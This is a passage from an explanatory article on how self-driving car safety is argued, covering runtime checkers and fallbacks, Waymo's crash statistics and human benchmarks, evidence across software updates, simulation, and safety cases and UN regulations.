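Braking can also be insufficient. In one of Hanselaar and colleagues' simulations, the checker detected a pedestrian very late, when the pedestrian only slightly overlapped the car's path. Steering a little to one side avoided collisions that braking in a straight line could not. But a fallback that can steer around people in traffic is a second planner, and it would be much harder to verify than a rule that applies the brakes.

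### The Safety Shell

Hanselaar and colleagues were trying to avoid unnecessary emergency stops. They cite an analysis of when self-driving test cars disengaged from automated driving, which found that 69% of cases came from limitations in software that was working as built and only 14% came from faults. A fallback that brakes whenever two descriptions of the scene disagree would therefore brake often.

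The Safety Shell runs two or three complete driving systems side by side. Each system, called a channel, builds its own description of the scene and plans a trajectory that continues the trip. An arbiter tests every trajectory against every description. If the trajectory in use looks dangerous, the arbiter calculates the last moment at which emergency braking would still prevent the harm. While that moment is far off, the arbiter waits, because the channel may correct itself or a false detection may disappear. As the moment gets closer, the arbiter switches to another channel whose trajectory is safe. It uses emergency braking only if no channel offers a safe trajectory and almost no time remains (0.4 seconds in the tests).

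In one test, a pedestrian was about to step into the road. The first channel estimated that she was well away from it, while the second located her correctly. The arbiter kept the first channel in control with 1.6 seconds left before the last safe moment. It switched to the second channel a tenth of a second later, when the time left reached the 1.5 seconds set for that channel. The car continued its trip without an emergency stop.

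The team compared this with several other designs, including one based on RSS. The RSS-based design had three descriptions of the scene but only one planner. If any description showed the car breaking a safe distance, the car had to make a fixed response, usually hard braking. For these tests, one of the descriptions contained a pedestrian who did not exist:

| Location of the false pedestrian | Design | Trips completed | Peak braking (m/s²) |
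| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In the car's lane | RSS-based | 0% | 8 |
| In the car's lane | Safety Shell | 100% | 0.2 |
| Crossing as the car turned left | RSS-based | 89% | 8 |
| Crossing as the car turned left | Safety Shell | 100% | 3.6 |

In the left turn, a car with no false detection also braked at about 3.6 metres per second squared just to get round the corner, so the false pedestrian had almost no effect on the Safety Shell.

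When two of the three descriptions missed a real pedestrian or vehicle, neither the RSS-based design nor the three-channel Safety Shell hit anything. The RSS-based car completed half of those trips, and the Safety Shell completed all of them. A Safety Shell with only two channels, both of which missed the object, collided every time. Adding planners helped the car keep going, but avoiding the collision still depended on one accurate description.

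The designers ran these 2023 simulations themselves and assumed that any channel without a deliberate fault could predict movements accurately for three seconds. They placed other road users only ahead of the car or beside it, so a hard stop counted as discomfort or a lost trip, never as a rear-end crash. With traffic behind the car, the RSS-based design would probably have done worse in the tests with a false pedestrian.

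The Safety Shell loses much of Simplex's appeal because it usually falls back from one complex planner to another and uses the simple manoeuvre only as a last resort. Hanselaar and colleagues acknowledge that no method exists for measuring how much the unknown weaknesses of two channels overlap. They also set the threshold for unreasonable risk by the experimenter's subjective judgement, which would be hard to defend in a safety case.

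### When a checker causes as much harm as it prevents

In an example with invented figures, a planner outputs 100 dangerous trajectories in a million situations, and each would cause harm. The checker catches 99% of them, and the fallback then prevents the harm. The checker also wrongly rejects 0.1% of safe trajectories, or about 1,000. One in 1,000 of these false interventions causes harm, such as a rear-end crash. The checker and fallback therefore prevent about 99 harms and cause about one.

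Now suppose the planner becomes 100 times better, so that it outputs one dangerous trajectory in a million situations. If the checker hasn't changed, it prevents about one harm in those million situations and still causes one. Nearly all of its interventions are now false alarms. If the planner improved further, the car would be safer without the checker.

More generally, the checker causes more harm than it prevents once the planner's error rate *e* falls below roughly

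$$\frac{f \times h}{d}$$

where *f* is the share of safe trajectories that the checker rejects, *h* is the chance that a false intervention causes harm, and *d* is the share of dangerous trajectories that it catches. In this example the threshold is about one in a million. It would be higher if the planner's remaining errors were mostly ones the checker also misses, because *d* would fall.

This arithmetic is the strongest case against rule-based fallbacks. Developers of end-to-end systems argue more broadly that hand-written code limits a good learned driver. Vijay Badrinarayanan of Wayve says pre-programmed safety logic becomes brittle in unusual situations. Mobileye executives Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), in *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*, argued against Tesla's plan at the time to replace its mixture of learned components and code with a single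 network. But in *Autonomous decisions*, Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024) concede that an object list may be too simple to represent the real scene. A checker that relies on the list will therefore keep misjudging some scenes, however much an end-to-end planner improves.

On this view, rules are useful while the planner is poor but become a liability as it improves. A developer that kept them forever would eventually injure people just to satisfy its written safety argument.

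One reply is that improving a planner 100-fold may take a very long time. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz give an example in which a million cars each drive for an hour a day, using a model with 1,000 flaws that each cause a failure once in a billion hours. The fleet has about one failure a day. Making the model ten times more reliable means finding and fixing 900 of the flaws. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz estimate that this would take around three years, assuming a new flaw turns up every day. But flaws turn up less often as fewer remain, which roughly doubles the time to a little over six years. A second tenfold improvement would take about another six. They acknowledge that nobody knows how real failures are distributed, so the true time could be shorter or longer, and a developer could also find flaws faster in simulation.

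Average improvement also gives little protection against a bad software release. Before August 2025, Waymo's cars kept out of the way of priority vehicles without passing school buses, but one change to prediction made them start passing the buses. A rule that the developer doesn't change between releases can catch that kind of regression if its inputs are still correct.

A planner also can't reliably learn every legal duty by imitating people. In the Austin incident in January, five other vehicles passed the same school bus. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz mention that Tesla had to filter its training data to remove examples of human drivers rolling through stop signs. Somebody still has to decide on the rule, even if they apply it to the data instead of the car. More data may not remove the oddest errors either. Srikanth Thirumalai of Waymo told Axios that "even the best AI models with trillions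 of parameters still hallucinate".

The example also counts every harm equally, but the planner's one remaining error might be driving into a pedestrian at full speed, while the typical harm from a false intervention might be a dented bumper. If hitting the pedestrian is 20 times as bad, the checker still prevents about 20 times as much harm as it causes. False interventions aren't always minor, as the crash at 44 kilometres per hour shows, but people inside a car have seat belts and airbags that a pedestrian lacks.

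A developer can also restrict the checker to severe cases. It might reject a trajectory only if the car would hit a person at a dangerous speed and the planner has almost no time left to correct itself. Suppose this narrower checker catches only 60% of dangerous trajectories but wrongly rejects just 0.001% of safe ones. With the other invented figures unchanged, the results per million situations are:

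| Planner | Checker | Harms prevented | Harms caused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Broad | 99 | 1 |
| Original | Narrow | 60 | 0.01 |
| 100 times better | Broad | 0.99 | 1 |
| 100 times better | Narrow | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The broad checker is the better choice for the original planner, but the narrow one is better once the planner improves. So the case against fallbacks holds for a checker with fixed thresholds but is much weaker for one that developers adjust as the planner improves. However, a narrow checker aimed at severe collisions would let a car creep past a stopped school bus unless engineers add a separate rule against this and accept the false interventions it causes.

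Choosing the thresholds also requires knowing how often the planner makes dangerous errors. If a developer narrows the checker because it believes the planner errs once in a million situations, but the true rate is once in 10,000, the car will cause about 40 harms per million situations, almost all of which the broad checker would have prevented. Distinguishing those rates takes a great deal of driving, particularly for fatal errors.

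## What crash statistics can and cannot show

A company whose cars have driven far enough can argue for their safety without mentioning planners or checkers. It counts the crashes that hurt people, divides by the miles driven, and compares the result with human drivers. According to this statistical argument, the car is safe because its measured rate of harm is low enough. Nobody has to read an object list or verify a rule, so the argument seems well suited to end-to-end models. It has four premises:

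1. The company counts all the harm.
2. The human benchmark is comparable.
3. The sample is large enough.
4. The cars on the road next month will resemble the ones that produced the record.

Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo. Joseph Young, a spokesman for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, says Waymo has driven enough to study and voluntarily releases its mileage (quoted in Zipper, 2026, *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*).

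### Waymo's record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles (miles with no human driver in the car) in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's *Safety Impact*, a web page that the company updates regularly, compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
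| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |

Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death over that distance at the benchmark rate, while Waymo had about 3. Chance affects a count this small, but the standard 95% interval for a count of 3 runs from 0.6 to 8.8, and even 8.8 would be 85% below the benchmark. The sample is therefore large enough to show a big reduction in these crashes.

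The reduction varies by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For pedestrians the figures are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. Front-to-rear crashes fell much less, from 169 to 88, and now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. A false intervention could cause this kind of crash, but even a careful car can do little to stop another driver from hitting it from behind. The public totals don't distinguish between these explanations.

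*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't require mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types among human drivers with the mix among driverless cars from every company that files federal reports. This method can't produce a crash rate, but its results point in the same direction as those of Waymo's studies.

### What Waymo counts

NHTSA requires robotaxi companies to report crashes regardless of fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces one such report from June 2026. A Waymo was waiting at a red light in Scottsdale when a speeding SUV hit it from behind, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

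The companies also have to report very minor contact. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mile per hour. Human drivers rarely call the police about such bumps, so comparing all crashes would make Waymo look worse than it is. The main comparison therefore uses injuries and airbag deployments.

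Waymo's crash comparison omits some kinds of harm. Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has a police report that grades the injury, so its total of three could rise as reports arrive. If it doubled to six, the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a Waymo braked suddenly and the driver behind swerved into a cyclist, that crash would not be counted. Police data on human drivers has the same gap, so the comparison is fair, but the count is incomplete. The comparison also omits dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus.

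### How Waymo builds the benchmark

The benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and total mileage for passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo then makes two important adjustments.

Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are never reported to police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be roughly 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag-deployment or serious-injury crashes, so those human benchmarks are too low if some of these crashes go unreported.

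The other adjustment is for location. Suppose human drivers have 8 crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 3.2. If a robotaxi fleet does 70% of its driving downtown, the right benchmark is 6.2. Waymo divides each area into small cells and weights the human crash rate in each cell by how much its fleet drives there. Crash rates are also higher late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for time of day because the public mileage data gives only annual averages.

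The benchmark also includes drunk drivers, distracted drivers and old cars. Waymo agrees that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable, but nobody has good data on how many miles they drive. The evidence on old cars is better. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general. The reductions were 86% and 90% against drivers of the newest cars, so newer vehicles explain very little of the difference.

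Waymo has driven only limited distances on freeways and restricts the benchmark comparison to surface streets. Its published crash rates therefore provide no evidence about a car that stops in a fast lane, one of the places where a simple fallback is most dangerous.

### What critics dispute

Several of the researchers Zipper interviewed don't accept that Waymo has shown its cars to be safer. Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's Mcity transport centre, said he hadn't seen an unbiased, transparent analysis and didn't have the raw data. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data. Anyone can match its list of crashes to the federal reports and redo the calculation, though they have to rely on the company's own mileage count. Liu also objected that Waymo mostly drives on streets with limits of 35 miles per hour or less. Leaving freeways out of the benchmark addresses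 much of this objection, but the location adjustment works by area and doesn't match roads by speed.

Phil Koopman pointed out that Waymo's cars are empty for about half of their mileage in California. Empty cars have no occupants to injure, so he would expect robotaxis to do only a third as much harm to occupants as ordinary taxis. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that deployed airbags fell by as much as crashes that caused injuries. As a crude correction, tripling Waymo's three serious-injury crashes to nine would still leave it 84% below the benchmark.

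Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues that a company can't claim its car is safe without disclosing how much help people give it. Waymo's cars sometimes request information from remote workers, and the company responded that an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, had found that its remote assistance programme follows industry best practice. An audit of practices doesn't measure how many crashes the workers prevent. But the crash record covers the whole service, including the remote workers, so the missing figure matters mainly if Waymo later reduces their number or gives them more work.

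Other outside researchers are more persuaded. In a June update, Waymo (2026) quotes Carol Flannagan, a research professor at UMTRI, who says that the company now drives enough to compare crash rates directly and that consistent results across cities strengthen the conclusions. The objections so far could plausibly shrink the reported reduction in injuries, but it is hard to see how they could eliminate it.

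### Deaths and the rule of three

Deaths are a different matter because they are so rare. If a fleet has *r* fatal crashes per mile on average, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is approximately $e^{-rn}$. That chance falls to 5% when

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad rn = \ln 20 \approx 3 \quad \text{and} \quad r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a fleet has no events in *n* miles, we can say with 95% confidence that its event rate is below 3/*n* per mile, because at any higher rate a clean record of that length would have been less than 5% likely. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

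The RAND Corporation, a research institute, made the same calculation in an influential 2016 study. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a company would need about 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars were at least as safe. RAND estimated that more ambitious claims would require up to hundreds of billions of miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye wanted cars to be a thousand times safer than human drivers. They estimated that showing this would take about 30 billion miles and concluded that the statistical approach was infeasible. Waymo's commercial service has since driven nearly 275 million miles, but RAND's 275-million-mile threshold applies only to a record with no deaths.

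When Zipper wrote in January 2026, Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, noted that this is a higher death rate than the national average of about one per 80 million miles. However, two deaths are too few to show whether Waymo's cars are more or less deadly than average. Average drivers would have had about 1.6 deaths over the same distance. The 95% interval for Waymo's true rate runs from about one death per 520 million miles to one per 18 million, or from about a sixth of the national average to four times that average.

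The two figures also measure different things. The national average counts each death once, even if two cars were involved and both contributed miles, while Waymo's figure counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars. This difference makes Waymo look worse. On the other hand, the national average includes freeways and rural roads, which Waymo has mostly avoided.

Another death followed in August 2026, after a car in Dallas struck a man and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). This death won't affect the June figures, and Dallas isn't one of the five areas they cover.

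Waymo's director of safety research, Trent Victor, agrees that the company hasn't driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. At 4 million miles a week, roughly its pace in June, Waymo would reach that total in about eight more years, or sooner if its fleet keeps growing.

### Which software the miles describe

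The 271 million miles come from many versions of Waymo's software. Koopman suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major updates, because an update can make a car much more dangerous overnight.

Waymo defends pooling miles across versions by noting that researchers who study automatic emergency braking often combine cars from several manufacturers, and that splitting the miles into smaller groups makes real differences harder to detect. This is a good defence for measuring whether Waymo's cars have reduced crashes so far. Whether the next release is safe is a separate question, for which Waymo relies on its safety case and pre-release tests. It uses the crash record afterwards to check that the process worked.

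The crash record of a single release can't establish much about serious injuries. Suppose Waymo runs one release for four weeks, or 16 million miles, and nobody is seriously hurt. By the rule of three, the rate is below 3/16, or about 0.19 per million miles, barely under the human benchmark of 0.21. A release ten times as dangerous as Waymo's past record would still have about a one in six chance of finishing the four weeks without a serious-injury crash. Showing that the release matched the past record of roughly 0.01 would take about 300 million miles without such a crash, or nearly a year and a half at the same weekly mileage.

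More common types of crash give a faster warning. At Waymo's usual rate, 16 million miles would include about 11 injury crashes. A release that doubled the rate would cause about 21, and the company would probably notice within the month. This helps only if a new fault causes minor crashes as well as serious ones. A fault that appeared only at high speed might kill someone without changing the number of minor injuries. The release that made Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses caused no reported collisions.

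The recent record suggests stability. Waymo's figures through March 2026 covered about 220 million miles and imply about three serious crashes. The June figures add roughly 50 million miles, and the implied total still rounds to three. If no serious crashes occurred in those three months, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.06 per million miles for that period, well below the benchmark. This is evidence about the kind of updates Waymo made in those months, but weaker evidence about a larger change, such as a new foundation model.

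### Why retraining makes old miles harder to use

Engineers who change one part of a modular stack can argue that the change was local. If they rewrite the code that predicts what cyclists will do, the programs that detect traffic lights and control the brakes stay the same, so old evidence about those programs still applies. This argument was never conclusive, since a change to prediction caused Waymo's cars to drive past the school buses, but engineers could at least list what hadn't changed.

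Retraining one large model can remove most of that list. If developers add recordings of cargo bikes and retrain the whole network, the training adjusts numbers throughout it, including ones that also affect how the car responds to stop signs. Most behaviour will probably stay the same or improve, but retraining leaves no unchanged component that the old evidence still describes.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took the strictest view, that changing even one line of planning code means starting the count again. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise accepts testing as support for a reliability claim only if the testing was done on the same version of the software. Taken literally, this rule would make the statistical argument useless for any company that updates its cars every few weeks. It also ignores relevant evidence, because a company whose last 20 releases were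 all safe has some reason to trust the next one.

Ordinary Bayesian methods require an assessor to state a probability for every possible crash rate before seeing any data. Nobody can justify such detail, and the answer depends heavily on these probabilities when crashes are rare. In conservative Bayesian inference, developed by researchers including Lorenzo Strigini and Bev Littlewood, the assessor states only one or two beliefs, and the method calculates the most pessimistic answer consistent with them.

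Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to self-driving cars. Suppose an assessor believes with probability θ that the fatality rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, and wants to show that it is below a higher limit *p*. The worst case is that the rate is either exactly ε or just above *p*. After *n* miles without a death, the assessor's confidence is approximately

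$$C = \frac{\theta}{\theta + (1-\theta)\,e^{-(p-\varepsilon)n}}$$

Each mile without a fatality makes the bad possibility slightly less likely, so the assessor's confidence rises. If *p* is the human fatality rate, ε is a hundredth of it and θ is 90%, the assessor reaches 95% confidence after 69 million miles, compared with RAND's 275 million. If θ is only 10%, the assessor needs 476 million miles.

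A strong prior belief can reduce the driving needed by over 200 million miles, but someone has to justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest one possible basis, a learned core backed by simple safety channels that engineers can verify without machine learning. This is the fallback argument again, so an assessor who doubts its premises can't use it to justify the 90% and will need many more miles.

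For an update, the assessor adds a belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. These are the new miles needed to make the same claim about its successor:

| Belief that the new version is no worse | New miles without a death | Time at 4 million miles a week |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 5 weeks |
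| 80% | 170 million | About 10 months |

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, because the assessor started with a direct 90% belief that the old version met its goal but has only an indirect reason to trust the new one. Extra miles on the old version may not help, because after a very long clean record, the worst case is that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one falls in the remaining 20%.

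Old evidence has limited value when driving conditions change, even if the software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers the same car in the same city in a different season. In its example, the assessor is 90% sure that the new season is no more dangerous, and 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old season are worth about 120 from the new one. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

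Zhao and colleagues count a thoroughly retrained learning component as a significant change. They allow that the overall failure rate might still be treated as roughly constant if a fixed safety subsystem, built without machine learning, largely determines it. But they call this a first approximation, because changing the learned core also changes which failures the subsystem has to catch.

### Simulation in place of miles

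Miles driven by an old release are evidence about a new one only if we have reason to believe the new one is no worse, and simulation is the obvious way to check. In a closed-loop simulation, the software's actions move the simulated car and change what it senses next. Developers can run a new release through millions of dangerous situations in a few days without hurting anyone, then run the old release through the same situations for comparison.

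Simulation is already useful for comparing versions of driving software. Xiaomi built a simulator around a learned model of traffic and used it to rank six versions of its software. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) reports that the ranking matched road tests for two faults, hazardous lane changes and late braking, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.84 in absolute value. With only six versions, though, the true value behind the 0.84 could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.98. Both faults were also common enough to measure on the road, unlike serious crashes.

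*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses simulation to reduce, but not eliminate, the need for real drives. It compares the same scenarios in reality and in simulation, estimates how the results correlate, and then uses many additional simulated drives to make the estimate from real drives more precise. If the correlation is 0.9 and simulated drives are plentiful, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%, of what it was, which is equivalent to having about five times as many real drives. The method needs enough real events to establish the correlation, and Waymo has only about three serious crashes to pair with simulated ones. *Sim2Val* explicitly does not focus on the rarest and most extreme outcomes.

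Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raised the more basic problem that a simulator can predict the old planner's crash rate perfectly and still be wrong about a new planner. Suppose the new planner very rarely does something so odd that it confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulated drivers may not react as real ones would, because the simulator was tested only against the old planner, which never did anything like it. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) draws the same distinction between simulated traffic that matches real traffic on average and simulated traffic that reacts plausibly to whatever the car does. Developers need the second kind to assess a retrained planner.

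Research on the gap between simulation and real driving is growing, but much of it doesn't test whether a car that passes in simulation will also pass on the road, which is what a developer needs to know. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 235 studies. Only 61 combined different kinds of measurement, such as sensor accuracy, driving behaviour and safety outcomes, and even combining them doesn't establish which inaccuracies would change a test's result. More realistic camera images don't prove that simulation results will hold on the road either. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that models of sensors, vehicles and their surroundings aren't yet accurate enough to replace road testing completely.

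Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but people caused all of these crashes. A robotaxi may make quite different fatal errors, which a reconstruction of human crashes would not contain.

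Simulation can therefore show that a new release handles known dangers at least as well as the old one, which is a good reason to be more confident that it is no worse. Reaching 99% confidence that a retrained end-to-end model is no worse would require confidence about dangers nobody has thought to simulate.

### Planner and checker in one record

Waymo's cars drive with a planner and a checker, so their crash record measures the two together. Suppose two fleets each have three serious crashes over the same distance. In one, the planner produced three trajectories that would have caused serious crashes, and the checker caught none. In the other, the planner produced 300 and the checker caught 297. The crash records are identical, but without the checker, the first fleet would still have three serious crashes and the second would have 300.

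Waymo's miles are therefore neither evidence that a learned planner is safe without a checker nor proof that Waymo's own checker is necessary.

To measure the checker's effect, a company would have to log each decision the checker makes and work out what would have happened otherwise. Salako and Muhammad (2026) explain in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that this is hard because an intervention changes what happens next. If the checker rejects a trajectory, the car brakes and nobody gets hurt, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Engineers have to reconstruct the alternative from data recorded before the intervention, usually in simulation, and allow for how other drivers might have reacted.

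The log also has to separate missed dangers from unnecessary interventions. Salako and Muhammad give an example in which a checker makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, two of each kind. If the log recorded only the total, an assessor could not tell how many dangers the checker had missed. They found that even assessors who try to use such coarse data cautiously can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

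### Companies without the miles

A newcomer can't make the statistical argument until its cars have driven a long way without a driver. The American benchmark is 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so by the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash just to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

In July 2026, Tesla said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a safety monitor in the car and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo and the federal reports don't use "notable" as a category. Even if it covered every injury crash, average human drivers would have about a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one, based on the benchmark of 3.25 injury crashes per million miles for Austin, where Tesla's service began.

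James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that the total had passed one million miles by early September. If no serious-injury crash had occurred in that distance, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 3 per million miles, about 14 times the benchmark. Motorhead (2026), in a critical blog post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from federal filings that Tesla's robotaxi crashes have since risen faster than its miles. With so few miles, neither Tesla's claim nor this criticism can establish how its cars compare with human drivers.

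Tesla has far more miles from customers who use its supervised system, and says the system is 10 times safer than a human driver. US senators have asked for proof, as Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof* (2026) reports. Even if the figure is right, it measures the software together with a person who is supposed to watch the road and take over, so it can't show how the software would do alone. The mix of roads also differs. By Motorhead's account, only 42% of the miles in Tesla's October report were off the highway, while Waymo's comparison leaves freeways out.

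Wayve has less evidence so far. Transport for London licensed 15 Wayve cars for Uber's service, with safety drivers aboard at first, according to OECD's *Uber and Wayve Launch Licensed Self-Driving Robotaxis in London*. If each car drove 100 miles a day without a driver, the 15 cars would take about 26 years to cover 14 million miles. A much larger fleet could do it in months, but Wayve would have to justify putting that fleet on the road before it had the statistics.

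## What safety cases and regulators now ask for

Wayve has to put cars on the road before it has crash statistics, and Waymo can't use its statistics to show that next month's software is safe. Both companies therefore need claims about how the car is built as well as measurements of how it drives, which they combine in a safety case. Regulators have begun to require safety cases.

### Waymo's release criteria

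Waymo has to approve each software release before it has driven any rider-only miles. In their 2025 paper on absence of unreasonable risk, Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues set out twelve criteria for that decision, some of which are claims about design and others measured outcomes. The table sorts the main criteria, with invented evidence for the cyclist who swerves round a parked van.

| Kind of claim | What the criteria cover | Possible evidence for the cyclist |
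| --- | --- | --- |
| Design | Tracing hazards to causes in components, cybersecurity, meeting the software's requirements | A list of the ways the car could miss her, with a safeguard against each |
| Measured before release | Collision avoidance compared with an attentive human, predicted crash rates, conduct around vulnerable road users, obeying traffic rules | Results from thousands of simulated swerves |
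| Measured after release | Monitoring the fleet | Reports of cars passing cyclists too closely |

A checker can appear in the first row as a safeguard, for example against a planner proposing a trajectory through a cyclist. It affects the other rows only through the test results, because the tests cover the planner and checker together. The criteria don't require a particular software architecture, so a company could try to meet them with a single end-to-end model and no checker.

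Such a company would find the first row hardest, because an end-to-end model gives engineers few separate causes to guard against. The company would probably have to rely more heavily on simulation.

The criteria also leave a lot to judgement. Waymo's own staff decide whether a release has met them, and the releases that drove past school buses presumably went through such a process. The rules-of-the-road tests either didn't include that situation or didn't show how often the car would handle it wrongly.

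### Mobileye's two requirements

*The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2024) reduces safety to two requirements. The average time between a system's failures must be at least as long as for human drivers. The system must also eliminate unreasonable risk, and the company must be open about where it draws the line between reasonable and unreasonable risk.

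They argue for the second requirement first by pointing out that the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so matching it is a modest achievement. People also judge drivers by more than their crashes. For example, overtaking on a blind bend is reckless even if nothing is coming the other way.

The fleet in the earlier example, which cut total injuries by three quarters but tripled injuries to cyclists passing parked vans, would meet the first requirement easily. It would probably fail the second, unless the company could defend the extra injuries to cyclists as reasonable.

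The statistical argument fits the first requirement, and the fallback argument is one way to meet the second. A rule such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety defines the boundary with a formula, which can be used to check whether a gap of 25 metres is large enough. But Mobileye chooses the boundary and also sells the system that has to stay inside it. Publishing the boundary lets outsiders object to it, but this is useful only if somebody has the power to act on their objections.

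### A safety case for a model that takes instructions

A person can tell a car driven by a vision-language-action model to do something dangerous, a hazard that older safety cases didn't have to consider. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) presents a safety case for SimLingo, a research model that drives in the CARLA simulator, comments on its driving and follows instructions in ordinary language.

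They began with a standard hazard analysis. It lists what the system is supposed to do, asks how each function could fail in each driving situation, and rates how severe, likely and controllable the result would be. They then arranged the claims in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram in which each claim rests on smaller claims until engineers can support the smallest ones with evidence. From top to bottom, the case runs roughly as follows:

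- Top claim: SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use.
- Context: it drives in CARLA, its actions affect what it senses next, other vehicles and pedestrians behave randomly, and its sensor is a camera.
- Sub-claims: it processes camera information properly, reaches its destination, comments on the driving situation, keeps its actions aligned with language, rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones.
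- Claims about instructions: these are split by driving situation. The analysis lists nine, which are being at an intersection, changing lanes, making a U-turn, overtaking, speeding up, holding a constant speed, slowing down, stopping and reversing.
- Evidence: for each of the smallest claims, engineers look for support in the system's documentation and outputs.

The safety case needs the claim that SimLingo accepts safe instructions, because otherwise a model that rejected every instruction would pass. Standard hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so Yu and colleagues extended it with "safe events", which describe what should happen when the car follows a reasonable instruction. A checker likewise needs a claim about false interventions as well as one about the dangers it catches.

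The top claim covers only CARLA, a simulator in which nobody can be hurt, and a developer would need a new argument to make the same claim about San Francisco. The safety case is also a first demonstration of a method, and its top claim shouldn't be taken as a finding that SimLingo is safe.

Yu and colleagues use one model, SimLingo, to interpret the scene, decide whether an instruction is dangerous, and drive the car, without a separate checker. If a passenger says "reverse" and SimLingo fails to detect a pedestrian walking behind the car, that one failure may cause it both to accept the instruction and to carry it out.

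A checker would add a second line of argument beneath the claim about rejecting dangerous instructions. The new claim might be that if SimLingo accepts a dangerous instruction, a separate component rejects the resulting trajectory and the car stays where it is. Engineers would then have to support its premises, for instance by testing a rear-facing radar that doesn't depend on SimLingo's camera. The fallback is easy here because the car is already stationary and only has to stay put. On a fast road, the fallback would need more evidence than the checker would.

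Robotaxi passengers mostly choose only a destination, but remote workers already give the cars information that changes what they do. In Austin, a remote worker's mistaken "No" sent a Waymo past a school bus. A safety case could treat such an answer as an instruction that the car should sometimes refuse.

### The UN regulations

In June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where a government authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. The Global Technical Regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. It takes effect only when a country writes it into national law.

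GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises the main duties in the proposed Global Technical Regulation. A manufacturer must:

- run a safety management system, meaning company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks;
- test the driving system in simulation, on tracks and on real roads;
- document a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task;
- monitor vehicles after deployment and report what it finds.

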